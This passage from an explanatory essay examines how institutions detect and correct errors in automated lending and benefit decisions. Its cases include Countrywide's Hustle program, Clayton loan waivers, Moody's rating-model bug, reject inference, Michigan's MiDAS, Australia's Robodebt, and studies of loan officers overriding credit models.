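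The experts' figure is also disputed. The banks say that about 11,000 of the 28,882 loans came from field branches that did not use the new process. The government replied that loan processors had cleared most of those loans to close, which was the defining feature of the new process. The judge left the field-branch loans out when he calculated the penalty. The safest reading is that the defect rate was well above the company's 4% standard, but that its exact level depends on which loans and whose reviews one counts.

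The banks preferred a different standard. Executives from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac testified that their own reviews after purchase found material defects in 18% to 25% of all the loans they bought. By that standard, defects were normal and the buyers expected them. The testimony also means the two companies knew about a very high error rate across the industry and kept buying.

### What the courts decided

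In October 2013 a jury found Countrywide, its successor Bank of America, and Mairone liable for fraud in a civil case. The judge later imposed penalties of about $1.27 billion on the banks and $1 million on Mairone. On May 23, 2016, an appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered the lower court to enter judgment for the defendants.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the judgment in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016) because a broken promise is fraud only if the person making it never meant to keep it. Countrywide had promised in its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that future loans would be of "investment quality", but the government offered no evidence that anyone intended to break that promise when the company signed. Selling bad loans later, even knowingly, was therefore a breach of contract rather than fraud.

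The court had to view the evidence in the government's favor and could not weigh the witnesses' credibility, so it did not independently confirm the government's account. It concluded that this evidence showed "only post-contractual intentional breach", but did not find that the loans were good. It did not rule on the defendants' complaints about excluded evidence because it no longer needed to. It also did not decide whether staying silent about known defects can itself be fraud, since the trial judge had not put that theory to the jury.

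The law firm Davis Polk noted that the government could still win a similar case by proving that the defendant intended to deceive when it signed the contract or made a false statement afterward. In the Countrywide case, the government identified no later statement. The contracts already promised that the loans would be of good quality, so Countrywide could keep delivering them without anyone having to vouch for them again.

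### When people did the checking

Before buying mortgages to turn into securities, banks hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans. Keith Johnson, its former president, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that Clayton was the largest such company in the United States and Europe. HuffPost reported that its clients included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. Clayton typically checked about 10% of the loans on offer, but as few as 5% in the last months of the boom.

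The Commission's final report, published in 2011, covers 911,039 loans that Clayton reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007. Clayton found that 54% met the guidelines and another 18% fell short but had strengths that made up for it. It failed the remaining 28%. The banks then bought, or "waived in", 39% of the failed loans anyway. These were about 11% of all the loans Clayton reviewed.

A waiver isn't always a mistake. The bank may know something the reviewer doesn't, or may think the reviewer was too strict. It can also use a bad review to bargain for a lower price. The lower price protects the bank, but not the investor who later buys a security backed by the loan, unless the bank passes on both the discount and the reason for it. The Commission found that the banks did not tell investors about the waivers.

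The loans that nobody sampled were probably a bigger problem than the waivers. Suppose a bank is buying 1,000 loans and Clayton reviews 100 of them. Clayton fails 28, and the bank sends back 17 and waives the failures on the other 11 so it can buy them. If the 900 unreviewed loans are like the sample, 252 of them would also fail, and the bank buys them all. It has removed 17 of 280 bad loans, or 6%. Without waivers, it would have removed 28, or 10%. To remove most of the bad loans, the bank would have had to treat the 28% failure rate as a warning about the whole pool, and either review many more loans or refuse to buy the pool.

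This calculation assumes a random sample. If Clayton's clients asked it to look at the most suspicious loans, the rest would have been better than the sample. Johnson also testified that as many as 2.5 million potentially toxic mortgages got through. That figure seems to rest on the same assumption, since multiplying 28% of 911,000 by ten gives about 2.55 million. Two weeks after the hearing, Clayton told the Commission that Johnson's claims were "inaccurate", according to HuffPost. It objected in particular to the suggestion that up to 28% of the loans its clients passed on to investors had failed to meet basic standards. Clayton had a business reason to dispute the claim, but it was right that the failure rate in a sample isn't the failure rate of the loans that banks finally sold.

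A 2010 report of investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes a coding error in the model Moody's used to rate constant proportion debt obligations. These were complicated notes whose returns depended on leveraged bets that large companies would not default. An analyst discovered early in 2007 that the error had raised the model's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. A correction of 3.5 notches would lower a note with the top rating of Aaa to between Aa3 and A1.

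A Moody's rating committee met in Europe to discuss the error and voted to leave the ratings unchanged, partly because it feared that changing them would hurt the company's reputation. Moody's corrected the code, but investors who already held the notes kept relying on the old ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought no case because it was unsure that US courts had jurisdiction over the committee's actions in Europe.

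### Where correction stopped

All three institutions detected their errors. The table shows what happened at each step after that.

| Step | Countrywide | Banks that hired Clayton | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reviewers rated most of the loans high risk before funding | Reviewers failed 28% of a small sample | An analyst found the coding error |
| Report | Results reached the division's leaders, who then restricted them | Results reached the banks but not the investors | The rating committee learned of the error, but investors did not |
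| Repair | Staff corrected 5% of the errors before funding | Banks rejected 61% of the failed loans and bought the rest | The committee left the ratings in place |
| Learn | An internal review named the causes three months before the program closed | Samples shrank as the boom went on | The company corrected the code |

Moody's corrected its process but left the existing cases alone, while the banks corrected some of the cases and kept using the same process. Either could have truthfully told an outsider that it had acted on the error.

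In each case, acting on the bad news would have caused problems for the people who received it. If the Moody's committee had downgraded the notes, it would have had to explain why. A bank that rejected a whole pool of loans would have had nothing to securitize, and might have lost the seller's business to a rival. At Countrywide, Mairone told a manager that the division needed to reach $1.75 billion just to break even.

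The cost of doing nothing was less certain and came later. Suppose a lender earns $3,000 by selling a loan it knows is defective, and loses $50,000 if the buyer discovers the defect and makes the lender buy the loan back. Selling is profitable on average as long as the chance of a repurchase is below 6%. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought too many loans to examine each one beforehand, and carried out only limited reviews afterward. They enforced repurchases much more heavily after 2008. People running a division that might not survive the year may not worry much about even a 20% chance of a loss two years later, because somebody else would bear it.

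That is roughly what happened. Bank of America bought Countrywide in 2008, and the repurchase demands that came up in the case went to Bank of America. Mairone's lawyers, Rosenkranz, Orenstein and colleagues, argue in *Reply Brief for Defendant-Appellant Rebecca Mairone* (2015) that she did not profit personally and that many people in the division agreed on every important decision, including the November 29 order. This is a fair objection to singling her out. But that agreement also makes the failure harder to prevent, since replacing one executive would have left in place the same targets, the same bonuses and several colleagues who had seen the same reports.

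### Did the software cause the failure?

One view is that automation was the cause. Only loans that CLUES accepted could go through the High Speed Swim Lane, so the process would not have existed without the software. The government's lawyers compared Countrywide to a farmer who fires his fruit inspectors, replaces them with a machine that doesn't work, and keeps promising good peaches.

The comparison is misleading because Countrywide had already combined its CLUES software with human underwriters for years. A government witness testified that the division's earlier process, which used both, produced good loans. If that is right, the software stayed the same while the human checks disappeared and quality fell. This supports the other view, that automation only made the checks easy to remove.

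But there is evidence that removing the underwriters made no difference. The defendants' expert used the government experts' results to estimate that about 41% of the division's other loans were materially defective, compared with 42.8% of the program's. The government's statistician, Charles Cowan, told the judge that he had stopped the review early because "we hadn't found a difference between Hustle, non-Hustle". He gave the jury other reasons, and the judge did not let the defendants question him about the comparison or present their own. Strassberg and colleagues respond to the story about the peaches that nobody can say the machine made things worse without knowing how many bad peaches the inspectors let through.

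The government argues that the rest of the division was no longer a fair comparison. By December 2007 the field branches had also removed underwriters, relied on CLUES and let loan specialists do underwriting tasks, and the whole division had the same speed bonuses and suspension of pay penalties. In January 2008 the branches' defect rate was over 66%. If the changes had spread this way, one would expect similar defect rates. Comparing loans made before and after December would help settle this. If about 41% of the branches' loans were already defective while underwriters still checked them, the underwriters were catching very little and the pressure to lend was probably the main problem. If defects jumped only afterward, losing the underwriters mattered more, although its effect would still be hard to separate from that of the bonuses.

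The trial record therefore can't show how many defects came from removing the underwriters. It shows much more clearly why the company left defects uncorrected once it knew about them, and software had little to do with that. Clayton's clients ignored findings from human reviewers for similar reasons. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reached the same view of the crisis as a whole, which it called the result of "human action and inaction, not of Mother Nature or computer models ...". That conclusion is broad, and the Commission did not test how automated underwriting affected the checks around it.

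When underwriters make the decisions themselves, a lender can't remove them without stopping its lending or openly giving the decision to someone else. With software making the decisions, Countrywide could remove the underwriters and approve loans faster than before. Fundings went up, and the loans still had an "Accept" from the same system. The main sign that anything was missing was in the quality reports, and after November 29 Mairone was supposed to be the only person who received them.

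## How does an institution find the people it wrongly refused?

Countrywide's reviewers could find bad loans because each loan had a file, a borrower and a growing record of payments, and defaults would eventually have exposed many of the worst. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant never sees the payments that would prove it wrong. If Mr. Hale really does earn $9,000 a month and would have paid on time for thirty years, the lender's file on him still ends with the refusal, just like the file of a rejected applicant who would have defaulted within a year.

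Suppose a lender uses a model that refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants. Of the 700 who receive loans, 40 default, and the lender can list them by name. Its accounts would look the same whether 20 or 200 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. Managers who respond only to errors they can count will respond to defaults, usually by refusing more people.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

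An institution learns outcomes, such as repayment, only for the cases it let through. This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) says that past decision making "blinds us to the true outcome" of refused cases. In bail decisions, likewise, nobody learns whether a defendant the judge jailed would have returned to court.

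Retraining a model can hide its wrongful refusals. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) used three sets of real loans with known outcomes to simulate a bank that lent only to people its model approved and retrained the model on those loans. The bank found out which of its loans went bad, but never which of the people it refused would have repaid. Over repeated rounds, accuracy fell slightly while two other standard measures improved, so the model seemed to be getting better as its data became more one-sided.

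The usual workaround is reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid and adds those estimates to the data. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to its approved loans, uses it to score the refused applicants, and labels the riskiest as defaulters and the rest as good borrowers. It then fits a new model to everyone. But if the first model wrongly treats a recent change of job as a danger sign, it will label refused applicants who changed jobs as defaulters, and the second model will be fitted to data that appear to confirm the mistake. Tom (2024) writes in *Reject Inference* that this kind of inference "provides no new information", but also finds that models built only on approved loans extrapolate quite well.

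Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test the workaround properly in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. They trained models in several ways and looked at the 20% to 40% of these applicants that each model ranked safest. When the model was trained without data on refused applicants, an average of 23.9% of this group fell behind for at least three months in a row. The best form of reject inference, which labels only a carefully chosen few of the refused, lowered the figure to 22.1%. Assuming that every refused applicant would default raised it to 31.4%.

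Better statistics may not help much more. One standard correction needs a fact that helps to predict repayment but played no part in the decision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows that a lender that uses every predictive fact it has leaves none for this correction. The paper re-examines a 2013 study, which Bücker co-wrote, of 9,780 applications to a German bank. That study relied on how long applicants had lived at their current address, which the bank had hardly used but which also hardly predicted repayment. The data therefore fit almost any account of how well the bank chose. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, a good borrower's odds of acceptance could have been 1.6 times or 630,000 times a bad borrower's.

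A lender can also look up how refused applicants handled loans they got elsewhere. But those who found another lender may not be typical, and applying elsewhere can itself do harm. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found that one extra credit check on a person's record lowered their credit score by five points on average. This raised defaults over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative marks on their records, but did not affect people with clean records. A refused applicant's default on a later loan therefore doesn't prove that the refusal was right.

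### What lenient officers reveal

When people make the decisions, their disagreements provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose a bank assigns similar applications at random to two loan officers. Out of every 100, the strict officer approves 60, of whom 5 default, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 8 default. The lenient officer's 20 extra loans produced 3 extra defaults. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer does, then about 17 of the 20 people whom only the strict officer would refuse would repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses such differences to train models as well as to test them.

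Much of this method comes from research on bail. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) recounts that Lakkaraju and colleagues set out the selective labels problem in 2017. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this problem when comparing an algorithm with judges. Courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed. The researchers take the defendants released by lenient judges and let the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail, until the share in jail matches that of stricter judges. They then compare the crimes committed by those still free. A bank could use the same steps to test whether a model is better than its strict officers at choosing whom to refuse.

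The comparison provides no evidence about applicants whom every officer refuses. Officers may also know things that aren't in the data. If the lenient officer approved a cook with a low score because she knew the restaurant was thriving, his repayments provide little evidence about other people with low scores. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this kind of hidden knowledge, which means the data give only a range for some measures of an algorithm's error.

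A uniform rule removes even this partial evidence. In the data that *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines, the American online lender LendingClub refused 337,277 applications in 2012. More than half of them, 180,903, had credit scores below 660, and LendingClub made no loans in that group. It could reasonably guess how applicants at 655 would have repaid by looking at borrowers just above the cutoff, but it had no repayment records for anyone near 600. The lender studied in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) approves and prices its loans with no human involvement, so it has no lenient officers to learn from. When many lenders share one rule, refused applicants also can't supply the missing repayment records by borrowing elsewhere.

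Freddie Mac's test of its own software depended on loans that the 1995 version would have turned down but a lender had already made. If the lender had relied on that version to approve loans, those borrowers would have had nothing to repay, and the test could not have shown that a looser standard would work.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

An institution that has removed disagreement can deliberately restore some by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose that 200 of a lender's 300 refused applicants would have repaid, but its model predicts that only 120 would. The lender approves a random 5% of the 300, which is 15 loans, and about 10 are repaid, compared with the 6 the model predicted. If the model were right, 10 or more would be repaid only about 3% of the time, so the lender has good reason to think that the model underestimates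 repayment.

Fifteen loans give only a rough estimate of the repayment rate. Ten repayments out of 15 are consistent with a true rate from about 38% to 88%. If the lender repeats the trial every month for a year and about 120 of the 180 loans are repaid, the range narrows to between 60% and 74%.

The trial also costs money. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $3,000, the first 15 loans lose $5,000. Approving all 300 applicants would lose $100,000, so the lender was right not to approve them as a group, even though two-thirds would have repaid. To correct its error, it has to learn which applicants would repay. Suppose 150 of the 300 had recently changed jobs, and 135 of those would have repaid. Lending to all 150 would earn $135,000 and lose $45,000. A year of random approvals would include about 90 such borrowers, which is enough to notice the pattern, but the first 15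 loans would include only seven or eight.

At Monedo, 66% of the randomly approved loans went bad, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way. The random sample came from all applicants, including some whom Monedo would have approved anyway. Kozodoi and colleagues report that Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% is a typical bad rate for accepted loans, then about 16% to 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. Most of its refusals were therefore justified, but Monedo couldn't have established that from its ordinary loans.

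Random approval is most practical for small, short loans. If five of a mortgage lender's first 15 randomly approved loans defaulted and it lost $50,000 on each, the test would cost $250,000, and the results might take years. In Andrews's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, the economist Laura Blattner says some financial technology companies lend to people with low scores to learn who repays.

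The trial leaves about five of the 15 borrowers with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record, after the lender's own model predicted that they would probably fail. The lender can limit this harm by keeping the loans small and leaving out the riskiest applicants. But it then learns nothing about the people it left out, and someone who repays a small loan might not have managed a large one. It is less troubling that two people with the same file get different answers because of a random number, since without the trial the lender would have refused both.

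### Michigan's fraud findings

Approving some applicants at random lets the lender estimate how many people it wrongly refuses, but it doesn't help the other 285. An appeal starts with the individual, who often knows something the institution doesn't. Two government benefit systems show how many errors appeals can miss. Both used software to identify people who had supposedly received money they weren't entitled to, which is like refusing a claim after paying it.

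Michigan's unemployment agency ran its MiDAS system without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, on cases going back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology. Fraud requires intent, so judging a case properly means finding out what the claimant knew and meant, which had been the job of the agency's staff. MiDAS compared records and issued findings of fraud when they didn't match. Some of the mismatches weren't real, because an employer might report wages as covering a whole quarter when the worker had earned them only in the weeks before claiming benefits.

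The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 in all. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. In most of the reversed cases the agency had overpaid the claimant, but the software was wrong to conclude that the claimant had intended to deceive.

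The state auditor found in 2016 that many people couldn't appeal in time because the agency hadn't notified them properly. Among those who did appeal, the fraud finding stood in only 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). For comparison, judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of all cases in the year to September 2016.

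About 92% of the appealed findings did not hold up, and neither did 85% of the computer's findings that nobody had appealed. The 8% were therefore a fairly good guide to the rest, although the agency could have dismissed them as unrepresentative because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. When so many appeals succeed, an institution should immediately check a sample of the cases in which nobody appealed.

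Michigan reviewed its automated findings of unemployment fraud late and under pressure. A first review, involving the US Department of Labor, found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), Michigan congressman Sander Levin then called for a review of all the automated findings. The state's unemployment agency finished its review in August 2017, almost four years after the automated decisions began, and was refunding more than $20.8 million.

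### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme inferred welfare debts from annual tax data. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so the software spread each annual total evenly over the year. Before the scheme began in 2015, staff had investigated mismatches between tax data and reported earnings, and could ask employers for payroll records.

A student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then receives benefits for the other half and correctly reports no earnings, has an annual income of A$13,000. That averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed steady earnings all year. Students were especially unlikely to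 have them because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, the report of an earlier inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. Each ruling could correct one person's debt, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. Other people never replied to their letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

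By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government relied on averaging until November 2019, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The courts forced the government to change course. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, the same report notes, and in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

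Wrongful refusals are harder to find in lending. Michigan could reopen its files and count its errors because payslips show what somebody earned in 2014, but no document can show whether Mr. Hale would have repaid a loan he never got. A person who receives a bill also has a strong reason to object, while a refused borrower usually has no right to the loan and may apply elsewhere. The institutions' incentives differ too, because a lender gives up profit when it refuses a good borrower, while a government collects money from a false debt for as long as people pay it.

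### What a refused person needs to know

Suppose a lender refuses Mr. Hale a loan because his credit report includes a $600 monthly car payment that belongs to another Mr. Hale. A letter saying that his debts are too high for his income gives him nothing to check. If the letter lists the $600 payment and the name of the car lender, he can quickly spot the mistake.

The person refused therefore needs the figures behind the decision, their sources, and a list of which ones the institution estimated. Someone accused under Robodebt could explain the error only if they knew the software had averaged their income. They also needed evidence, which was hard to find because the scheme covered payments back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. The notice has to give the evidence that would change the decision and the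 deadline for sending it, and it has to arrive while the person can still act. Michigan's agency has been introducing a new system with plain-language letters, News From The States reports.

US law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but a complicated model's refusal may not have one clear reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) simulates refusals and finds each applicant's leading reason by comparing that applicant with others who passed. Changing the comparison group switched the leading reason from missed payments to revolving debt, such as credit cards, for 11% of applicants, and the other way for 5%. An applicant could disprove the missed payments on appeal and still be refused over the card debt.

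Advice on how to qualify next time may not help applicants discover that they were wrongly refused. In an example from *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), every plan offered to a refused mortgage applicant includes finding a co-borrower. That may be good advice if the file is correct, but an applicant whose income is understated in the file needs to see the income figure.

Even with a perfect letter, Mr. Hale can only correct facts about himself. He can't know whether the model overestimates the risk of lending to restaurant managers. The lender would have to learn that from random approvals or from officers who disagree with the model. But his appeal can help other people if the lender records why it succeeded. One misplaced car payment may be a clerical slip, but if forty appeals in a month succeed for the same reason, the lender is probably matching credit reports to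 the wrong people and should recheck the applicants who never appealed.

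## Do people who review a model's decisions catch its errors?

People who review a lending model's decisions before they take effect catch some of its errors, but they also overrule good decisions. In the most detailed study of loan officers who do this, the two effects roughly cancel out. Reviewers do better when they know something the model doesn't and have the time, the authority and a reason to act on it.

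### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. Suppose the software approves Mr. Hale for a loan based on an income of $9,000 a month, although his bank statements show deposits of $7,000 a month. An underwriter might notice the difference and approve him anyway because the software did, or might never open the statements because the software raised no warning.

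A reviewer who passes a bad file may have relied on the software for good reason, not out of bias. Suppose checking a file costs $20 and an error costs $1,000. If the software makes one error in 100 files, checking them all costs $2,000 and saves at most $1,000, so she is right not to check. But if it makes five errors and she believes it makes one, she trusts it too much and gives up $5,000 in savings to avoid $2,000 in costs.

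She may also miss the deposits because she is short of time, even if she trusts neither the software nor Mr. Hale. An underwriter with 100 files to review in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

All three cases look the same in the lender's records, because each time the reviewer agreed with the software and the loan was bad. To tell them apart, the lender could plant files with known errors, give some reviewers more time, and tell others how often the software is wrong. If extra time helps, the reviewers were rushed. If the true error rate changes what they do, they had misjudged the software. If neither makes a difference, they may be following the software out of habit, or checking may take more effort than they think it is worth.

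Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a model that is better than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### A lender that brought people back

Jansen and colleagues compared software with people who worked without it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies loan officers who see a model's advice and then make the final decision, at a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers to decide with the model's advice.

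The company brought people back because it was struggling to grow, not because of bad loans. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer make up for a risky borrower by charging more, and it refused too many applicants for the company to grow easily. The new officers were there largely to find good borrowers among the people the model turned down.

The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. It suggests terms even when it recommends rejecting the applicant. An officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application.

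These officers often overrode the model. Of the 18,490 loans from 2024 that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 60.9% went to applicants whom the model had marked for refusal. The data leave out everyone the officers turned down, so this isn't the share of the model's refusals that they overturned. On average, the officers also lent more than the model suggested (161,846 yuan against 126,947), charged less interest (14.5% against 18.2%), and gave borrowers longer to repay (25 months against 17).

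Chen and colleagues measured the officers' effect by comparing the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the model's terms. The officers' changes reduced profit by an average of 0.495% of the amount lent, although they increased it on 52% of the loans. The average is negative because the officers' worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained. With the most extreme 1% at each end capped, the results ranged from 27% below the model's to 11% above.

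The officers' written comments help explain when they did well. Relative to the model, officers did 0.86 percentage points better than on other loans when they wrote that the borrower's family would help, and 0.60 points better when they explained a lawsuit. Lawsuits usually suggest risk, but one officer noted that the client was the plaintiff.

The officers did worse when they had a reason to be lenient. Their results were 1.05 points lower for borrowers from their home province, and 0.70 points lower when they were behind their colleagues' usual pace of approvals. The company encouraged the officers to compete by showing everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in their meeting room. Results were also 0.68 points lower in industries the officer rarely handled, and 0.37 points lower in the half hour before dinner.

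The biggest drop, 1.39 points, was for borrowers who already owed money to other lenders. In 2025, Chen and colleagues attributed this to the cases being too complex for the officers. In their 2026 revision, they attributed it to algorithm aversion, because the officers overruled the model even though it is better at analyzing many debts. The data fit both explanations. If the cases are too complex, a lender could train officers to handle them, but if officers distrust the model, the lender might stop them from overruling it on those cases.

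Together, these factors explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' results. They are useful for designing the job, but a manager can't use them to judge whether a particular override is right.

### When loan quality began to count

At first the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, although officers who approved more loans were likely to earn larger bonuses. On July 1, 2024, it began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months.

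The officers then made better use of what they knew. The advantage on loans with family support rose from 0.41 points in the first half of the year to 1.34 in the second. The loss on borrowers from an officer's home province shrank from 1.58 points to 0.40, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Other problems got worse. The loss on borrowers with debts elsewhere doubled, from 1.01 to 2.03 points. Busy hours, which had made no measurable difference before, now reduced the officers' results by 0.65 points. Chen and colleagues think this is because paying attention to quality took more mental effort. Falling behind coworkers also did more harm than before, which makes sense because half of the evaluation still rewarded volume.

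The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so other events in the second half of 2024 may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern is plausible, because the new policy gave the officers a reason to look harder at each borrower but no extra time to do it.

### Did the officers correct the model or just overrule it?

The estimate of the officers' average effect depends on what the company would have earned by following the model, which nobody can observe. For applicants the model would have refused, the 2025 version of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* assumes a loan at the model's suggested rate. In the revised version, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used the average rate on the previous month's loans, because the company could have lent the money to somebody else. With this lower rate, the officers' estimated average effect on the same 18,490 loans changed from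 −0.495% to +0.209%, and the estimated share of loans they improved rose to 57%.

The second assumption is more realistic, since few risky applicants might accept the very high rates the model suggested for them. But if one reasonable assumption can change the sign of the result, the safest conclusion is that the average effect was close to zero.

Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects to a different assumption in both versions, that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the model's. Suppose the model would refuse an applicant but still suggests a loan amount of 50,000 yuan. An officer lends 200,000, the borrower defaults, and the company loses half, or 100,000 yuan. The comparison also counts a loss of 25,000 against the model, on a loan it advised against. This understates the damage in the cases where the officer's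 decision was worst. When such a borrower repays, the comparison makes the opposite mistake and counts a profit for the model on a loan it would have refused.

Liu suggests estimating how the risk of default changes with the size, rate and length of a loan, or using the model's own risk scores.

Liu's other objection, which matters more for error correction, is that the data include only loans that the officers approved. If an officer turned down someone the model had approved, she may have caught a wrongful approval, but her decision doesn't appear in the results. The study therefore provides evidence about how people correct a model's refusals, but almost none about how well they catch its bad approvals. Liu would worry little if officers rejected less than 5% of the applicants the model approved, but much more if they rejected 20% or 30%.

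American mortgage lenders also turn down some applicants whom the software approves. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) note in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that lenders often impose tougher standards than the government-sponsored companies' automated underwriting systems. These rejections don't necessarily show that a person found an error, because the underwriter may only be applying a second rule, such as a higher minimum credit score, to the same hard information.

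People who can refuse applicants whom the software accepts may discriminate. In Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), differences in recorded risk explain most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of it. So prejudice seems to account for little of the gap, but this doesn't show that the refusals were correct.

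### Adjusting the model with and without private knowledge

A randomized experiment gives better evidence that human discretion can help. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied suppliers that let customers pay for goods later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose model gives each customer a credit score and recommends a credit limit. A supplier's credit staff often knew things about a customer that the model didn't, but they usually needed the platform's report to get credit approved, and many employers restricted how far staff could depart from it.

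On November 30, 2018, the platform gave about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to add their own private information. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could use their judgment and still meet their employer's paperwork requirements. The two groups should have known their customers equally well, so the experiment mainly tested what happens when people get permission to use what they know.

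Over the next three months, the suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations. They shifted credit toward customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Even so, their customers' payment records and later credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports larger falls in credit risk and larger increases in sales orders.

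According to the 2019 draft, credit risk improved only among private customers with no social media accounts, about whom the model presumably had the least data. The suppliers' notes suggest they had other information, such as one customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow it 45 days. When suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but gained more orders. This may have been deliberate, because suppliers want sales as well as prompt payment, while the model predicts only payment.

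These findings warrant caution because three months is a short time to judge credit decisions, one measure of success was the platform's own score, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The experiment also didn't compare discretion with no discretion, because even before the slider was added, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average.

Credit rating agencies also let their staff adjust a model, with much worse results. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt divided into layers, with the safest layer paid first. One agency's model calculated how much of each CDO qualified for the top rating, AAA. In 84% of cases, the agency gave that rating to a larger share than the model supported. On average, the adjustment added 12.1%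 of the CDO to the AAA layer. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the smallest AAA layers, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

CDOs with larger adjustments tended to suffer more severe downgrades later. If the analysts had known something good about these CDOs that the model had missed, the ones with large adjustments should have held up as well as the others. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), concludes that the AAA layers had on average only enough protection for a BBB rating, after accounting for the adjustments and a loosened default standard.

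The banks that assembled CDOs could run the agency's software for free, so they often knew roughly what result the model would give before they asked for a rating. If they didn't like the agency's rating, they could go to a competitor. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, which suggests that business pressure led to at least some of the adjustments.

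Suppliers and rating agencies both had the discretion to override a model, but only the suppliers had much to lose by using that discretion badly. A supplier that misjudges a customer may not get paid, while a rating agency that overrates a CDO wins the business and investors bear most of the loss.

### When does a worker stop checking?

A reviewer may stop checking even if she is neither biased nor rushed. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. She picks the option that is best for her, given the effort each takes and how much she gains from a correct result. The institution usually has more at stake than she does.

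In an invented example, suppose an underwriter gets 90 of 100 files right by hand. Each file costs her $30 in effort, and a right decision is worth $200 more to her than a wrong one. Working by hand is worth 0.9 × $200 − $30 = $150 per file to her. Using software that gets 80 right takes no effort, so without any checks it is worth 0.8 × $200 = $160 per file.

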